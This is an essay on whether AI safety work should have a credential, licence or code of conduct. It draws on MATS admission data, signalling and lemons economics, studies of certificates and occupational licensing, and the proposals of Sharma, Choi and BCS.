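Courses are the easiest credentials for the programmer to get. BlueDot Impact teaches AI safety online and issues a numbered certificate for its technical course, as one participant's from February 2026 shows. ARENA is a bootcamp where participants practise the machine learning engineering that safety research needs. Finishing either shows effort and some knowledge.

MATS asks applicants which courses and programmes they have done, according to *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, part of the unsigned analysis. The analysis's summary concludes that this list probably adds little to selection, and suggests questions that would show how deeply applicants have engaged with AI safety. If that is right, BlueDot's certificate is unlikely to get the programmer into MATS, and the better reason to take the course is what it would teach her.

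A place on the MATS fellowship carries much more weight. Fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks on a research project with a mentor from an organisation such as Anthropic, Redwood Research or the UK's AI Security Institute. The summer 2026 programme was the largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, another part of the analysis, gives these admission figures for it:

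| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached mentors' review | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got an invitation to a work test or interview, or a similar response | 519 | 23.6% |
| Made at least one mentor group's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Language models did much of the early assessment. One screened out applicants who clearly fell short, and others scored the remaining applications against set criteria. Mentors made the later decisions, with each group ranking its own applicants.

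The MATS fellowship's acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, according to a MATS leader's comment on the forum post *AI safety undervalues founders*. Counting only applicants who completed every stage, the 2025 rate was about 7%. Two candidates who list "MATS fellow" on their CVs may therefore have faced quite different levels of competition, depending on the year they were accepted.

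SPAR, which is remote, part-time and unpaid, accepted about 300 people in one round, roughly three times as many as MATS. AI companies also run their own fellowships, where they can watch potential hires work for months. This gives the company far better evidence than an exam could, but other employers see only the company's famous name and whatever the fellow published.

### Selection and training

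MATS reports that 75% of the people who completed its programmes before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Earlier in 2026 it reported 80%, but for people who had graduated before 2025. The lower figure doesn't show that placement got worse, because it includes more recent graduates, who have had less time to find jobs.

Neither figure measures how much the fellowship helped. MATS picks about one applicant in eighteen (126 of 2,203), and many of those people might have found safety jobs without it. Selecting the most employable applicants could produce a high placement rate even if the programme taught them nothing.

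Former MATS fellows credit both the training and the programme's name. According to the unsigned MATS analysis, 32 respondents to a survey from the third quarter of 2025 said the programme had improved their research or technical skill, 30 said it had strengthened their résumé, 24 mentioned professional connections, and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor. The last three benefits help a person get hired but don't necessarily make them better at the work, and together they were mentioned more than twice as often as skill. However, only 123 people responded, successful alumni were probably more likely to respond, and people are not very good at judging what caused their own success.

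The waiting list offers a better comparison. In summer 2026, 63 applicants made at least one mentor group's list but did not get an offer. They were presumably a little weaker on average than the 126 who got offers, but much more similar to them than the other 2,000 applicants were. MATS could follow both groups for two years and compare their jobs and research. A large gap would suggest that the fellowship itself makes a difference, though it would take more work to tell whether the cause was the training or the MATS name.

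A place on the programme helps employers compare a fellow with rejected applicants more than with other fellows. *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings across three cohorts. Each calculation covered fewer than 70 fellows, and a model fitted to so few people usually predicts their ratings better than it would predict those of new fellows. Most of the difference between highly rated and average fellows therefore couldn't be seen at admission. The later stages don't distinguish much between fellows either, since about 80% of those who applied for a funded extension in recent cohorts got one.

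### An applicant without contacts

The programmer finishes BlueDot's course and applies to MATS. For the empirical track in summer 2026, the scoring formula was:

score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution was itself a weighted average of machine learning engineering (0.50), software engineering (0.30) and mathematics (0.20). Relevance was 1 if the applicant's experience directly matched the mentors' research, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant.

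Suppose the programmer gets 6 out of 10 for research skills, 4 for machine learning engineering, 9 for software engineering, 6 for mathematics and 7 for soft skills. Her technical execution score is 5.9. Because hospital software is distant from deception research, her total is 1.8 + 2.07 + 1.05, or about 4.9. With directly relevant experience, the same skills would have earned her 6.1. Raising her machine learning engineering score from 4 to 8 would add 0.7, so under this formula she would gain more from a small but relevant safety project than from another engineering course.

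Strangers have to be able to see that project, which affects what she chooses to work on. One MATS mentor, commenting on *AI safety undervalues founders*, described a conflict between careful thought and fellows' careers, which benefit most from legible projects. The mentor had once spent a three-month internship mostly thinking about AI safety, produced some blog posts, and considered the time well spent. Doing the same would leave the programmer with too little to show strangers. She would do better to pick a question she can answer in a few weekends, publish the code and write up the result, even if a harder question matters more.

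Applicants may undersell themselves. Hepburn talked to people he had rejected for a job and learned details that would have changed his ranking. One applicant had claimed only to be part of a group they had founded. He described some applicants as "capable, but unassessably so", and noted that assessing people properly takes a lot of time and money. A reviewer with hundreds of applications usually won't call the applicants they reject.

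If MATS turns her down, she can apply again, as it now runs three fellowships a year. Returning applicants do better than first-timers, mainly because more of them get through the early stages. They may have improved, or the less promising ones may have given up. She can also apply for jobs directly, but she will meet the same problem. Experienced professionals who tried to enter the field in 2026 described hundreds of hours of courses and applications, rejections without explanation, and employers who couldn't interpret credentials from other industries. These applicants often had no way of knowing whether they lacked skill or only evidence of it. Organisations reported hundreds of applicants for a single post, yet still struggled to fill some roles. These accounts come from people who chose to talk about their experience, so they can't show how often good applicants fail.

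### Why no certification has formed

Six explanations for the lack of a certification seem plausible. There is good evidence that some of the conditions they describe exist, but the claim that any of them has prevented a certification is an inference.

People in the field disagree about what safety workers should know, so they would struggle to agree on a syllabus. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, one critic claimed that half of MATS fellows finish the programme unable to explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. The MATS leader rejected the claim, but agreed that many mentors now care mainly about whether fellows can carry out research, and saw that as a good thing. Another commenter thought it mattered more that fellows want to understand how intelligence works than that they worry about the risk.

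Mentors also differ in the skills they look for. According to the unsigned analysis, those who study the inner workings of models favoured mathematics and research skills, while those who work on overseeing and controlling models favoured software engineering and soft skills. This difference explains the lack of a certification in alignment research better than the lack of one in model testing. The International Programme on AI Evaluations settled on ten modules, and few people would dispute that an engineer who tests models needs to write code and interpret statistics.

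Methods change quickly, but that alone doesn't prevent certification. ISTQB rewrote its AI testing syllabus to cover language models, and IAPP revises its exam every year. Unreliable methods are a bigger problem for an examiner than new ones. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI on a meeting of nearly 200 people, says AI safety still needs reliable measurements and enforceable standards. If experts can't agree whether a test has detected deception, they can't easily mark a candidate's answer about it.

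Organisations in the field also test applicants themselves. An employer whose staff can judge a deception experiment has less need for a certificate, and the people it hires have less reason to pay for one. Cost weakens this explanation, because sorting 2,203 applications is expensive and a credible exam could save organisations some of that work.

The small number of possible candidates may matter more. MATS had 527 alumni in mid-2026, while ISC2 wants another 3,000 people just for the trial of its AI security exam. If all 527 alumni paid the AIGP's non-member price of $799, the total of about $421,000 would have to cover a job analysis, question writing and expert examiners. The comparison is rough because many safety workers never went through MATS, but it may explain why a commercial certifier would start with security staff.

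The lack of legal demand is mostly an inference. Failure First advertised its red team certification partly on the grounds that enforcement of the EU AI Act would begin on 2 August 2026 and companies would need people to test their systems. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Even when those duties apply, requiring a company to test its system does not require the tester to hold a certificate. The AIGP grew without any law requiring it, so legal demand would probably help a technical certification but isn't essential.

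The absence of a suitable professional body is also an inference. Certification needs an organisation that can pay for an exam, recruit examiners and keep going after the initial enthusiasm fades. Early efforts in AI safety often depended on a few people. *Road To AI Safety Excellence* describes one person's initiative to build an online course for researchers. The initiative later closed. Today's training organisations are larger, but they select and teach the people they would have to examine. ISTQB and ISC2 already run exams, but they would have to recruit examiners from a field where most experts know one another.

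## Would a safety credential improve hiring?

A safety credential would probably help employers who can't judge technical work themselves, and applicants who know nobody in the field. It would help AI companies and specialist research groups much less, because they already test applicants and know many of the people they hire. Both predictions assume an exam that weak candidates find much harder than strong ones do. If a few weeks of coaching could get almost anyone through, employers would learn little from a pass.

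### When a credential separates strong candidates from weak ones

In economics, a signal is an observable fact about a person that others use to infer a quality they cannot see. *Job Market Signaling* (Michael Spence, 1973) introduced the standard model of signals in hiring. It compares hiring to buying a lottery ticket, since an employer commits money before learning how productive someone is. Applicants can change some of the facts an employer sees, such as their education, by spending time or money. Spence used the word "signal" only for these changeable facts, and asked when they would carry real information.

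Suppose a strong model tester is worth $140,000 to an employer over a first contract and a weak one is worth $100,000. The employer can't tell them apart but pays certified workers $40,000 more. The exam costs strong candidates $20,000 and weak candidates $50,000, counting fees, study time, retakes and stress.

| Candidate | Extra pay | Cost of preparing | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 40 | 20 | 20 |
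| Weak | 40 | 50 | −10 |
| Weak, after cheap coaching | 40 | 30 | 10 |

At first only the strong candidates take the exam. The employer finds that certified workers are worth 140 and the rest 100, so it has no reason to change what it pays. Spence called employer beliefs like these self-confirming.

Then a training company finds a way to coach weak candidates for 30. If the extra pay stays the same, everyone takes the exam, and the certificate no longer distinguishes strong candidates from weak ones. An employer that kept records would notice the drop in quality and pay less for the certificate. If half of all candidates are strong, the extra pay could settle at 30, with every strong candidate and a third of the weak ones certified, so one certified worker in four would be weak. The certificate would still be worth something, but much less than before the coaching.

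The signal works only if preparation takes less effort for people who are better at the job. A good memory makes the AIGP easier to pass but helps the insurance company's lawyer much less at work. Spence noted that the same characteristic can be a signal for one job and not for another. For the engineer who tests models, an exam on designing and analysing experiments would probably reflect ability better than one on recalling definitions.

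Making an exam harder doesn't necessarily make it more informative. If the exam always costs weak candidates two and a half times as much as strong ones, it will separate the two groups as long as its cost to strong candidates is between 16 and 40. An exam that costs strong candidates 38 sorts people no better than one that costs them 20, and it wastes another 18 for each person who takes it.

Even a signal that works perfectly can leave candidates worse off. If half the candidates are strong and there is no credential, the employer would pay everyone the average of 120. With the credential, strong candidates receive 140 but spend 20 to get it, which leaves them with 120 again, while weak candidates drop to 100. Strong candidates gain when they are rarer. If only a quarter of candidates are strong, the average is 110, so the credential leaves the strong ones 10 better off. Spence gave a similar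 example in which both groups would prefer no signal.

These sums leave out the value of putting the right person in the right job. A weak tester who clears a deceptive model could do far more damage than a pay difference of 40 suggests. So better sorting could be worth paying for in safety work, even if it wouldn't be in more routine jobs.

Spence also considered a case in which people could get education only in large increments. Everyone could manage the smallest increment, and the next wasn't worthwhile even for strong candidates, so neither worked as a signal. Someone entering AI safety faces a similar choice between an online course, which many people can finish, and a PhD, which takes years. An exam that took a strong candidate a few months to prepare for might provide a signal between the two.

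### Employers who cannot judge the work

Suppose the insurance company wants its own engineer to test the AI model that answers customers' questions. Nobody there can tell a good deception test from a bad one, so the lawyer could write the job advertisement but couldn't mark an applicant's work test.

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes what can happen when buyers can't see quality, with used cars as its main example. Owners know whether their cars are good and buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Owners of the best cars keep them, so the average quality of the cars for sale falls and buyers offer less.

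Akerlof showed that this can go on until nobody trades. Suppose car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times that to a buyer. At a price of 1, owners sell only cars with a quality below 1. The average car on sale has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. A lower price drives out more of the better cars, and at every price the average car on sale is worth less to a buyer than it costs. So no cars are sold, even though each is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

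The insurance company could face a milder version of this problem. It offers a salary that suits an average applicant, and the best engineers go to an AI company that recognises their skill and pays for it. If the insurance company then assumes that the remaining applicants are weak, it may lower its offer or decide not to hire. The comparison with cars isn't exact, because engineers don't always know how good they are, interviews reveal something about their ability, and an employer can dismiss an engineer if it notices that they are incompetent.

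Akerlof applied his argument to workers too. He wrote that an educational institution must certify an untrained worker's talents before a company can afford to use them, and that employers must find the institution credible. He quoted the economist George Stigler's view that "in a regime of ignorance Enrico Fermi would have been a gardener". He listed guarantees, brand names, licences, degrees and the Nobel Prize among the institutions that reduce uncertainty about quality.

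In these terms, a MATS fellowship works like a brand name. It is useful to people who know the brand, and the insurance company's recruiters probably don't. If a credential had a published standard, recruiters could at least look up what a holder had done to earn it.

The company could also do without a credential by paying an evaluation firm to test the model. A firm with a reputation to protect has some reason to do the work properly, and it can judge its own recruits. A certificate for individuals matters more to a company that needs a permanent employee or can't tell a good evaluation firm from a bad one either.

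### Applicants outside the network

Akerlof's account of lending in rural India better fits the hospital programmer who wants to test models. Village moneylenders charged 15%, 25% or even 50% interest, while large city banks lent at 6% to 10%. A newcomer who borrowed from a bank and tried to undercut the moneylender was likely to attract the worst borrowers and lose money because, unlike the moneylender, he didn't know the villagers.

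An AI safety organisation that relies on references has the same kind of local knowledge, so it can hire quickly and fairly safely among people its staff have worked with. A credential would give an unknown applicant, such as the programmer, a result that a stranger could understand.

A credential could also reduce the time employers spend sorting applications. Suppose 300 people apply for a job that 30 of them could do well, and all 300 have taken an exam that 80% of capable people and 20% of the others pass. Then 24 capable applicants and 54 others would pass. At half an hour each, reviewing only those 78 would take 39 hours, compared with 150 hours for all 300, and the share of capable applicants would rise from 10% to 31%.

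The employer would also have lost six capable people, one of whom may have been the best of the 300. That loss is reasonable if the employer needs one competent person to fill a post, but not if it wants an exceptional researcher. The loss would be much larger in the credential's first years. If only a tenth of the capable applicants had taken the exam, an employer that required a pass would keep two or three of the 30. Until most people in the field have had a chance to take the exam, employers should count a pass in an applicant's favour without requiring one.

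### Evidence on voluntary certificates

The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment with Coursera, which sells online courses. Athey and Palikot (2024), in *The Value of Non-Traditional Credentials in the Labor Market*, studied 880,000 people who had just earned certificates in business or computing subjects. All lived in developing countries or had no college degree. Coursera sent half of them up to two notifications encouraging them to show the certificate on LinkedIn, with a link that let them do so in two clicks. The control group got no reminder and had to copy the link by hand.

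Athey and Palikot then collected the LinkedIn profiles of about 40,000 participants, 8 to 12 months after the random assignment. The notifications raised the share of people who displayed the certificate by 2.8 percentage points. About 17% of the control group reported a new job, and the treatment group's rate was one percentage point higher, a relative increase of 6%. The relative increase for jobs related to the certificate was 9%, from a base of 13%. People whose backgrounds gave them the poorest job prospects benefited most.

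Both groups had earned certificates, so the result can't be due to one group having learned more. Athey and Palikot compared how complete the two groups' profiles were and found no sign that the effect came from the notifications prompting people to look for work or update their profiles.

They also estimated the effect of displaying the certificate among people who did so because of the notification. The estimated increase was 24 percentage points for any new job (standard error 13), so the data fit anything from no effect to an increase of about 50 points. For related jobs, it was 36 points (standard error 12). The effect is more likely real than not, but its size is very uncertain.

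This is encouraging for the hospital programmer, because most of these certificates came from single courses and would have been weaker evidence than a proper exam. But it doesn't fit easily with the MATS admissions analysis, which found that a list of completed courses probably adds little to selection. One explanation is that MATS's mentors can judge an applicant's research directly, while an ordinary recruiter reading LinkedIn can't. The experiment measured who got jobs, not how well they did them. If employers were only choosing certificate holders over equally good applicants, the certificates helped their holders without improving hiring.

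Earlier research suggests that employers value certificates but prefer traditional qualifications. Athey and Palikot describe a survey in which 103 human resources professionals viewed online courses favourably on a CV but thought them less likely than traditional credentials to demonstrate specific skills. They also describe experiments in which researchers sent employers fictitious CVs and found that online degrees helped applicants less than conventional ones. In an earlier study, Athey and Palikot also found large benefits from a programme that helped women applying for technology jobs build portfolios to show their technical skills.

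Employers of AI workers have rarely demanded certifications. They asked for one related to AI in only 2.5% of the 56 million American job advertisements from 2010 to 2020 that Gehlhaus and Pancorbo classified as AI jobs. This figure is an upper limit, because Gehlhaus and Pancorbo searched for broad terms such as "software" and "engineer". Large technology companies that sold AI certifications mostly didn't ask for them in their own advertisements. Employers can still use a certificate to choose between two applicants when the advertisement didn't mention one, and Gehlhaus and Pancorbo thought certifications were most useful alongside a degree and work experience.

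Surveys of pay cover government certification, which is not quite the same as a private exam. For *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market*, Kleiner and Krueger (2013) designed a national survey of American workers and found that government certification affected pay less than licensing did.

The gain from certification may also depend on who holds it. In an early draft of *Occupational Licensing Reduces Racial and Gender Wage Gaps*, Blair and Chung (2017) used a large US government income survey to compare certification with licensing. They reported that certification raised white men's pay as much as a licence did, but women and Black men gained less from certification than from a licence. A voluntary safety credential might therefore do less for people whom employers already tend to underestimate, though the comparison covers many occupations but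 not AI safety.

### Evidence on occupational licences

Licences produce larger pay differences, but the differences are harder to interpret because the law keeps unlicensed people out of the work. Kleiner and Krueger found that 29% of American employees had a licence and that licensing was associated with about 18% higher wages. Some of that difference may reflect better workers, and some may come from the shortage of workers that licensing creates.

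In a summary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, Maury Gittleman, Mark Klee and Morris Kleiner reported that workers with a government licence or certificate had higher wages and better benefits, and were more likely to be employed. They left open whether this was because occupations had used political influence to restrict supply or because the workers had earned reputations that employers valued. Only the second would improve hiring. In *The influence of occupational licensing and regulation* (2017), Kleiner argues that buyers can learn about a practitioner's quality from government certification, which has less of a monopoly effect than licensing.

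Blair and Chung provide better evidence that a licence can give employers information about workers. In their 2017 draft, licensing reduced the wage gap between Black and white men by 43%, and the gap between women and white men by 36% to 40%. Black men gained most from licences that people with felony convictions couldn't get. Such a licence showed employers that the holder had no felony record, which some might otherwise have doubted.

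*Job Market Signaling Through Occupational Licensing* (Blair and Chung, 2025), the published version of this work, uses new data on laws that ban people with criminal records from licensed jobs. The extra pay for Black men was largest in occupations with such bans. This pattern was especially clear at small businesses and in states with "ban-the-box" laws, which restrict when employers may ask applicants about criminal records. A licence thus seemed to matter most where employers had few other ways to find out what they wanted to know.

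In *A Model of Occupational Licensing and Statistical Discrimination* (2020), Blair and Chung also predict a higher pay premium for groups that face a higher cost of licensing, because a licence is a more informative signal for those groups. A licence must have some cost to screen anyone out, but an infinitely costly one would screen out everyone.

Suppose people inside the AI safety network get free coaching for the model testers' exam, so that even weak insiders can pass at a cost of 30. Outsiders get no coaching, and preparing costs the strong ones 35 and the weak ones 60. If passing brings extra pay of 40, all the insiders sit the exam but only the strong outsiders do. A pass therefore shows that the hospital programmer, an outsider, is strong, but it doesn't distinguish strong insiders from weak ones. She also paid more to pass than the insiders did, and if her cost had been 45, she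 would not have sat the exam.

### A much smaller labour market

Blair and Chung's finding about small businesses probably applies best to AI safety, since an insurance company without safety researchers also lacks other ways to check an applicant. But an exam could misjudge someone's skill at testing models for deception, which is much harder to establish than a criminal record that a licensing board can look up.

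The 18% wage difference applies least to a safety credential. A voluntary credential wouldn't stop anyone from working, so it couldn't create the same shortage of workers. But if employers started to treat it as compulsory, it could keep people out of the field without any law requiring it.

A small field also makes it harder for employers to learn whether a credential works. In Spence's model, employers correct their beliefs by watching how their hires perform. If 80% of certified testers performed well, compared with 60% of uncertified ones, an employer would need about 80 hires of each kind to have a good chance of telling that difference from luck. A group that hired ten testers a year, half of them certified, would need 16 years, and the exam would have changed by then. Employers could learn faster by pooling their records, but they would have to agree on what good performance means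 and be willing to share information about their staff.

Spence also showed that a useless requirement can last if employers believe that anyone without a certificate is weak. Every applicant then gets one, so employers never hire an uncertified person who might prove them wrong. An organisation can avoid this by continuing to hire some people without the credential and comparing them with certified hires.

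### Time that could go into research

When a job requires something scarce or hard to get, applicants may together spend as much on getting it as the jobs are worth to them, even if employers gain far less. Suppose 100 people compete for ten posts, each worth 40 more to them than their next best option. A one-in-ten chance of gaining 40 is worth 4, so each person could sensibly spend up to 4 to improve their odds. If they all spent 4, the total would be 400, as much as the ten people hired would gain from the posts.

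Much of the time candidates spent preparing for an AI safety exam would come out of research. If 500 people each prepared for 100 hours, that would total 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. Candidates might also choose what to study based on what the exam covers.

However, applicants already spend a lot of time on work tests, courses and unpaid projects, and one exam that several employers accepted could replace some of this. Preparation also isn't wasted if it teaches people to do the job. For example, someone who practises designing deception tests for an exam may later design better ones at work. Spence allowed that education could make people more productive, but added that if it benefits everyone enough, everyone will get it and it may stop working as a signal.

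A credential exam could save strong applicants time if AI companies accepted a pass in place of their first coding test. But these companies trust their own tests and have little reason to drop them, so the exam could easily become one more stage of hiring.

### Fees and spare time

Exam fees and study time exclude some capable people. A fee like the AIGP's $799 is minor if an employer pays it, but could be a month's rent for someone out of work. Caring for children, working two jobs or living far from a test centre makes it harder to prepare without making a person worse at testing models.

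This is unfair, and it also weakens the signal, because the employer would be selecting partly for spare time. In the earlier example, a strong candidate with little money and no free evenings might face a cost of 45 and stay away, while a weak candidate with paid study leave faces 30 and takes the exam.

Certifiers can reduce the problem with fee waivers, online exams and free preparation materials, none of which has to make the exam easier. But free materials could reduce the effort weak candidates need to pass, as the coaching company did, so the exam has to be one that people can't pass through coaching alone. Existing routes into the field also exclude people, since unpaid programmes and self-funded projects favour those who can live for months without a salary. A credential that takes a few hundred dollars and a hundred hours of study may be less of a barrier.

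### Researchers who don't fit the mould

Employers who recruit through the same credential compete for the same people. An organisation could do better by considering people others overlook, such as a programmer who never finished college but has made excellent contributions to open-source software.

A credential that guaranteed a minimum standard would suit engineers who test models before release much better than it would suit exploratory researchers. One bad test could let a dangerous model through. A failed research project may produce only a paper that nobody cites, while a successful one could open up a new line of work, so a funder can reasonably back several unusual people and expect most of them to fail.

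Charitable funders could also pay for apprenticeships under experienced researchers, an option less attractive to ordinary companies. A company that trains a beginner for two years loses its investment if she then leaves for a competitor, but a donor who cares about AI safety as a whole may not mind if she moves to another safety organisation. Apprenticeships would cost more per person than an exam, and an organisation that took on many people and dismissed most of them within months would soon damage its reputation.

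Employers can avoid excluding unusual applicants by accepting equivalent evidence in place of a voluntary credential. A job advertisement might ask for the certificate or comparable published work. But someone at the employer has to be able to assess that work. The insurance company needed the certificate because nobody there could, so an unusual applicant would probably still do better at a specialist organisation.

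### One school of thought as the standard

An exam could turn one group's view of AI safety into the standard for everyone. Examiners would have to decide which risks matter and which methods are sound. Researchers who study the inner workings of models might write questions that people who design controls for untrusted models would consider secondary. New entrants would learn whatever the exam covered, and in ten years they would be writing the questions.

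Akerlof warned more generally that institutions that deal with uncertainty about quality tend to be large, so power can concentrate in them, "with ill consequences of their own". His warning is theoretical, and none of the labour-market studies measured whether a credential narrows what people research. The risk seems greater in AI safety, where experts still disagree about basic questions, than in accountancy.

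Examiners could limit the risk by testing skills that every school of thought needs, such as designing an experiment with a control condition and enough trials. In an exam for model testers, they could give credit for sound reasoning with any of several methods. The certifier could also recruit examiners from rival groups and replace them regularly. An equally neutral exam for alignment research as a whole would be much harder to write, because choosing the right question is a large part of the skill.

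Several competing credentials would spread the power more widely, but an outside employer would then have to decide which to trust. The insurance company wanted a certificate because it couldn't make that kind of judgement. The present system isn't neutral either, since MATS mentors choose fellows who suit their own research and funders choose which mentors to support. An applicant with an unpopular idea can at least try another mentor, but that might not help her if every employer wanted the same certificate.

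## Should safety work require a licence or a code of conduct?

A licence for AI safety work would be premature, because experts don't yet agree on what an engineer must do before approving a model. Experts could write a code of conduct now, but it would give engineers little power to resist an employer unless someone could enforce it. The US tried licensing software engineers, but the exam ended in 2019 because too few people took it.

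### What a profession adds to an exam

An exam shows what someone knew or could do on the day they took it. A profession also imposes duties that last as long as its members practise, and it can punish those who break them. Sharma (2025), who proposes licences for AI engineers, writes that American medical boards can fine doctors, require training, put them on probation, limit the work they do, and suspend or revoke their licences. The boards investigate complaints, hold formal hearings in some cases and let the parties appeal.

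Professionals also owe duties to people who never hired them. When a bridge collapses, people who live nearby suffer more than the client who paid for the design. American courts gradually let some third parties sue professionals for malpractice, meaning harm caused by work below the profession's standard. A professional can't escape this liability through a contract with the client.

These duties give professionals grounds to refuse an instruction. In Sharma's example, a hospital can't make a doctor see twice as many patients a day if that would force her to treat them badly. The American Medical Association forbids doctors to assist in torture, so a doctor who refuses can cite a rule of her profession as well as her own conscience.

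A code of conduct is much weaker without a licence behind it. TIME's *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* proposes a "Hinton Oath" for AI engineers, but a pledge only restrains people who take it seriously. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society for computing professionals, updated its code of ethics in 2018. Bryan Choi (2024) points out in *AI Malpractice* that professional ethics have no binding legal effect outside specially designated professions such as law and medicine. IAPP can revoke the AIGP of someone who breaks its code, but that person can usually keep doing the same job.

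### An engineer asked to sign

Suppose the hospital programmer gets a job testing models at an AI developer. Her manager asks her to sign off an evaluation that found no deception in 200 trials. She thinks 200 is too few. If the model deceived users in one conversation in 1,000, the chance of seeing no deception in 200 independent trials would be 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. She wants to run 3,000 trials, which would cut that chance to 5% but take another fortnight, and the launch is on Thursday.

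At present she can argue, refuse or resign. Employment or whistleblower law may protect her in some countries, but her refusal needn't delay the launch. Her position would depend on which professional powers existed:

| Arrangement | What the manager can do if she refuses | What she risks by signing |
|---|---|---|
| No code | Ask a colleague to sign, or launch without a signature | Her reputation, if the problem comes out |
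| Voluntary code | The same | Expulsion from the professional body |
| Compulsory registration for government work | Ask another registered colleague, or sell only to private customers | Her place on the register, and government work with it |
| Licence and compulsory signature | Ask another licensed colleague, who faces the same penalties | Her licence, and perhaps a malpractice claim |

A licence helps an engineer who objects to a launch only if the law also requires a licensed engineer's signature. Otherwise, her manager can launch without it. The profession must also punish careless signing, or the manager will find a licensed colleague who signs anything.

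Even with both rules in place, she might lose the argument. The manager could show that other developers also stop at 200 trials. Courts judge professionals mainly against the customary practice of their field, so an inadequate test may be acceptable if most developers use it. She would have a stronger case if her profession had published a standard for how rare a form of deception a test must detect. She may also be wrong about this model, and a licensed colleague could honestly decide that 200 trials were enough.

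### Sharma's licence for AI engineers

Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, would require engineers to hold a licence to build commercial AI products in the US. They would study at accredited universities, take compulsory courses in subjects such as safety and ethics, and prove their competence. They would then have to follow technical and ethical standards set by their profession. A federal board with equal numbers of practising and non-practising members would license and discipline them.

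She argues that competition pushes companies to release products too early, and that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules. Engineers make the decisions that cause many of the harms, so she would regulate them directly. One of her examples is the hundreds of AI tools built to diagnose Covid-19 or predict its course. Reviewers found basic errors in how developers had trained and tested them, but some hospitals were already using such tools. Under her proposal, an engineer who made such errors in a life-or-death system would be committing malpractice.

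Much AI safety work might fall outside this licence. Sharma exempts research labs and open-source communities because they don't build products for the public, so many alignment researchers wouldn't need a licence. She lets the board decide whether testing a model counts as AI engineering. But she would make whoever gives final approval responsible for everything from the training data to red teaming, so a licensed engineer could be liable for a test that unlicensed colleagues ran. The research exemption also leaves a gap, since an experimental model could do harm before anyone sells it.

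The policy adviser David Evan Harris mentioned the proposal at a US Senate subcommittee hearing, according to Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*.

### Choi on malpractice

Choi, who teaches law and computer science at Ohio State University, has a different test for when an occupation should count as a profession. The work must depend on judgement because the field is an inexact art, those judgements must carry a high risk of bad outcomes, and society must rely on the service. In *Software as a Profession*, Choi (2020) argued that software development met all three conditions. American courts, however, had rejected every attempt to hold software developers to a professional malpractice standard.

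A malpractice standard protects professionals as well as exposing them to claims. Jurors in a malpractice case decide only whether the professional departed from customary practice, whereas in an ordinary negligence case they decide for themselves whether the defendant took reasonable care. Choi thinks the malpractice standard suits fields where competent people disagree about how to do the work.

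Choi is less sure that the malpractice standard suits AI. In 2024 he thought that society didn't yet depend on AI as it does on other software, and that deep learning might lead experts towards more uniform methods. For now he prefers strict liability, under which a defendant pays for harm even if nobody proves carelessness. A reviewer for Jotwell, a website where academics discuss legal scholarship, agreed with him about the near term. In the longer term, Choi would apply the malpractice standard to matters of judgement, and ordinary negligence wherever experts had agreed on a baseline. His view that AI isn't yet essential may be the first part of his argument to become outdated.

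Sharma says Choi doubts that a professional standard of care suits AI engineers because their field is new and lacks agreed standards. Sharma thinks those are good reasons to create a profession, since its institutions would force the field to mature. Medicine gives her argument some support. In the mid-1800s, perhaps half of Harvard's medical students couldn't write, and surgeons went on operating with instruments they had dropped. Doctors campaigned for licences and longer training long before they could cure most diseases. But medical science was also improving, so it's hard to know how much of the later progress came from licensing.

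### The British proposal and its poll

In *Trustworthy Technology* (2025), BCS, formerly the British Computer Society, proposes compulsory registration for a narrower group. It wants every public sector technology job, including jobs with contractors, to require registration and a code of conduct, starting with senior staff. BCS defines high-impact roles to include work on automated decisions about essential services, sensitive personal data and critical infrastructure. The scheme would not cover an engineer at a private AI developer unless she worked on a government contract.

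In a statement republished by Business Biscuit, former BCS chief executive Rashik Parmar said that doctors can lose their place on a register and asked why AI professionals shouldn't be "licensed and registered too". BCS also called for clear whistleblowing routes for AI professionals whose employers ask them to act unethically.

To support the 2025 proposal, BCS commissioned a YouGov poll of 2,202 UK adults, held online on 6 and 7 August. BCS reports that 85% agreed that IT professionals should have to "join a public register and follow an independent Code of Conduct" if their systems affect the public. The statement they were shown included a comparison with doctors and lawyers. For AI roles with a high impact on people's lives, 82% agreed that professionals "should be required to hold Chartered, or professionally registered status". And 75% said they would trust a registered IT professional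 more, including 21% who would trust them a lot more.

With a random sample of this size, the margin of error on the 85% figure would be about one and a half percentage points. The wording is a bigger problem because the statements, as BCS gives them, mention an attractive safeguard without any drawback, such as higher fees or fewer people to do the work. BCS's report doesn't include the questionnaire, so readers can't check what respondents saw before they answered. BCS also claims "irrefutable" support for registering IT professionals in the public sector, but the 85% agreed with a statement about any system that affects the public.

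Respondents were less united on who should uphold standards. Half chose an independent professional body such as BCS, 46% the government, 42% employers and 41% a dedicated regulator, and they could evidently choose more than one. BCS keeps its own register, so it has an interest in the answer. The poll is decent evidence that Britons like the idea of accountable technologists, but not that registration would make AI safer. BCS also doesn't report asking about safety researchers.

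### How the US tried to license software engineers

Texas required a state licence to use the professional title "engineer". The state's engineering board began to license software engineers in June 1998, and asked two professional societies, ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, to help define the exams. ACM's governing council voted against licensing in May 1999, calling it "premature" and ineffective as a remedy for unreliable software. In June 2000 the council withdrew ACM from the societies' joint committee because it thought the committee's work had become too closely tied to licensing. ACM's magazine, Communications of the ACM, printed both motions.

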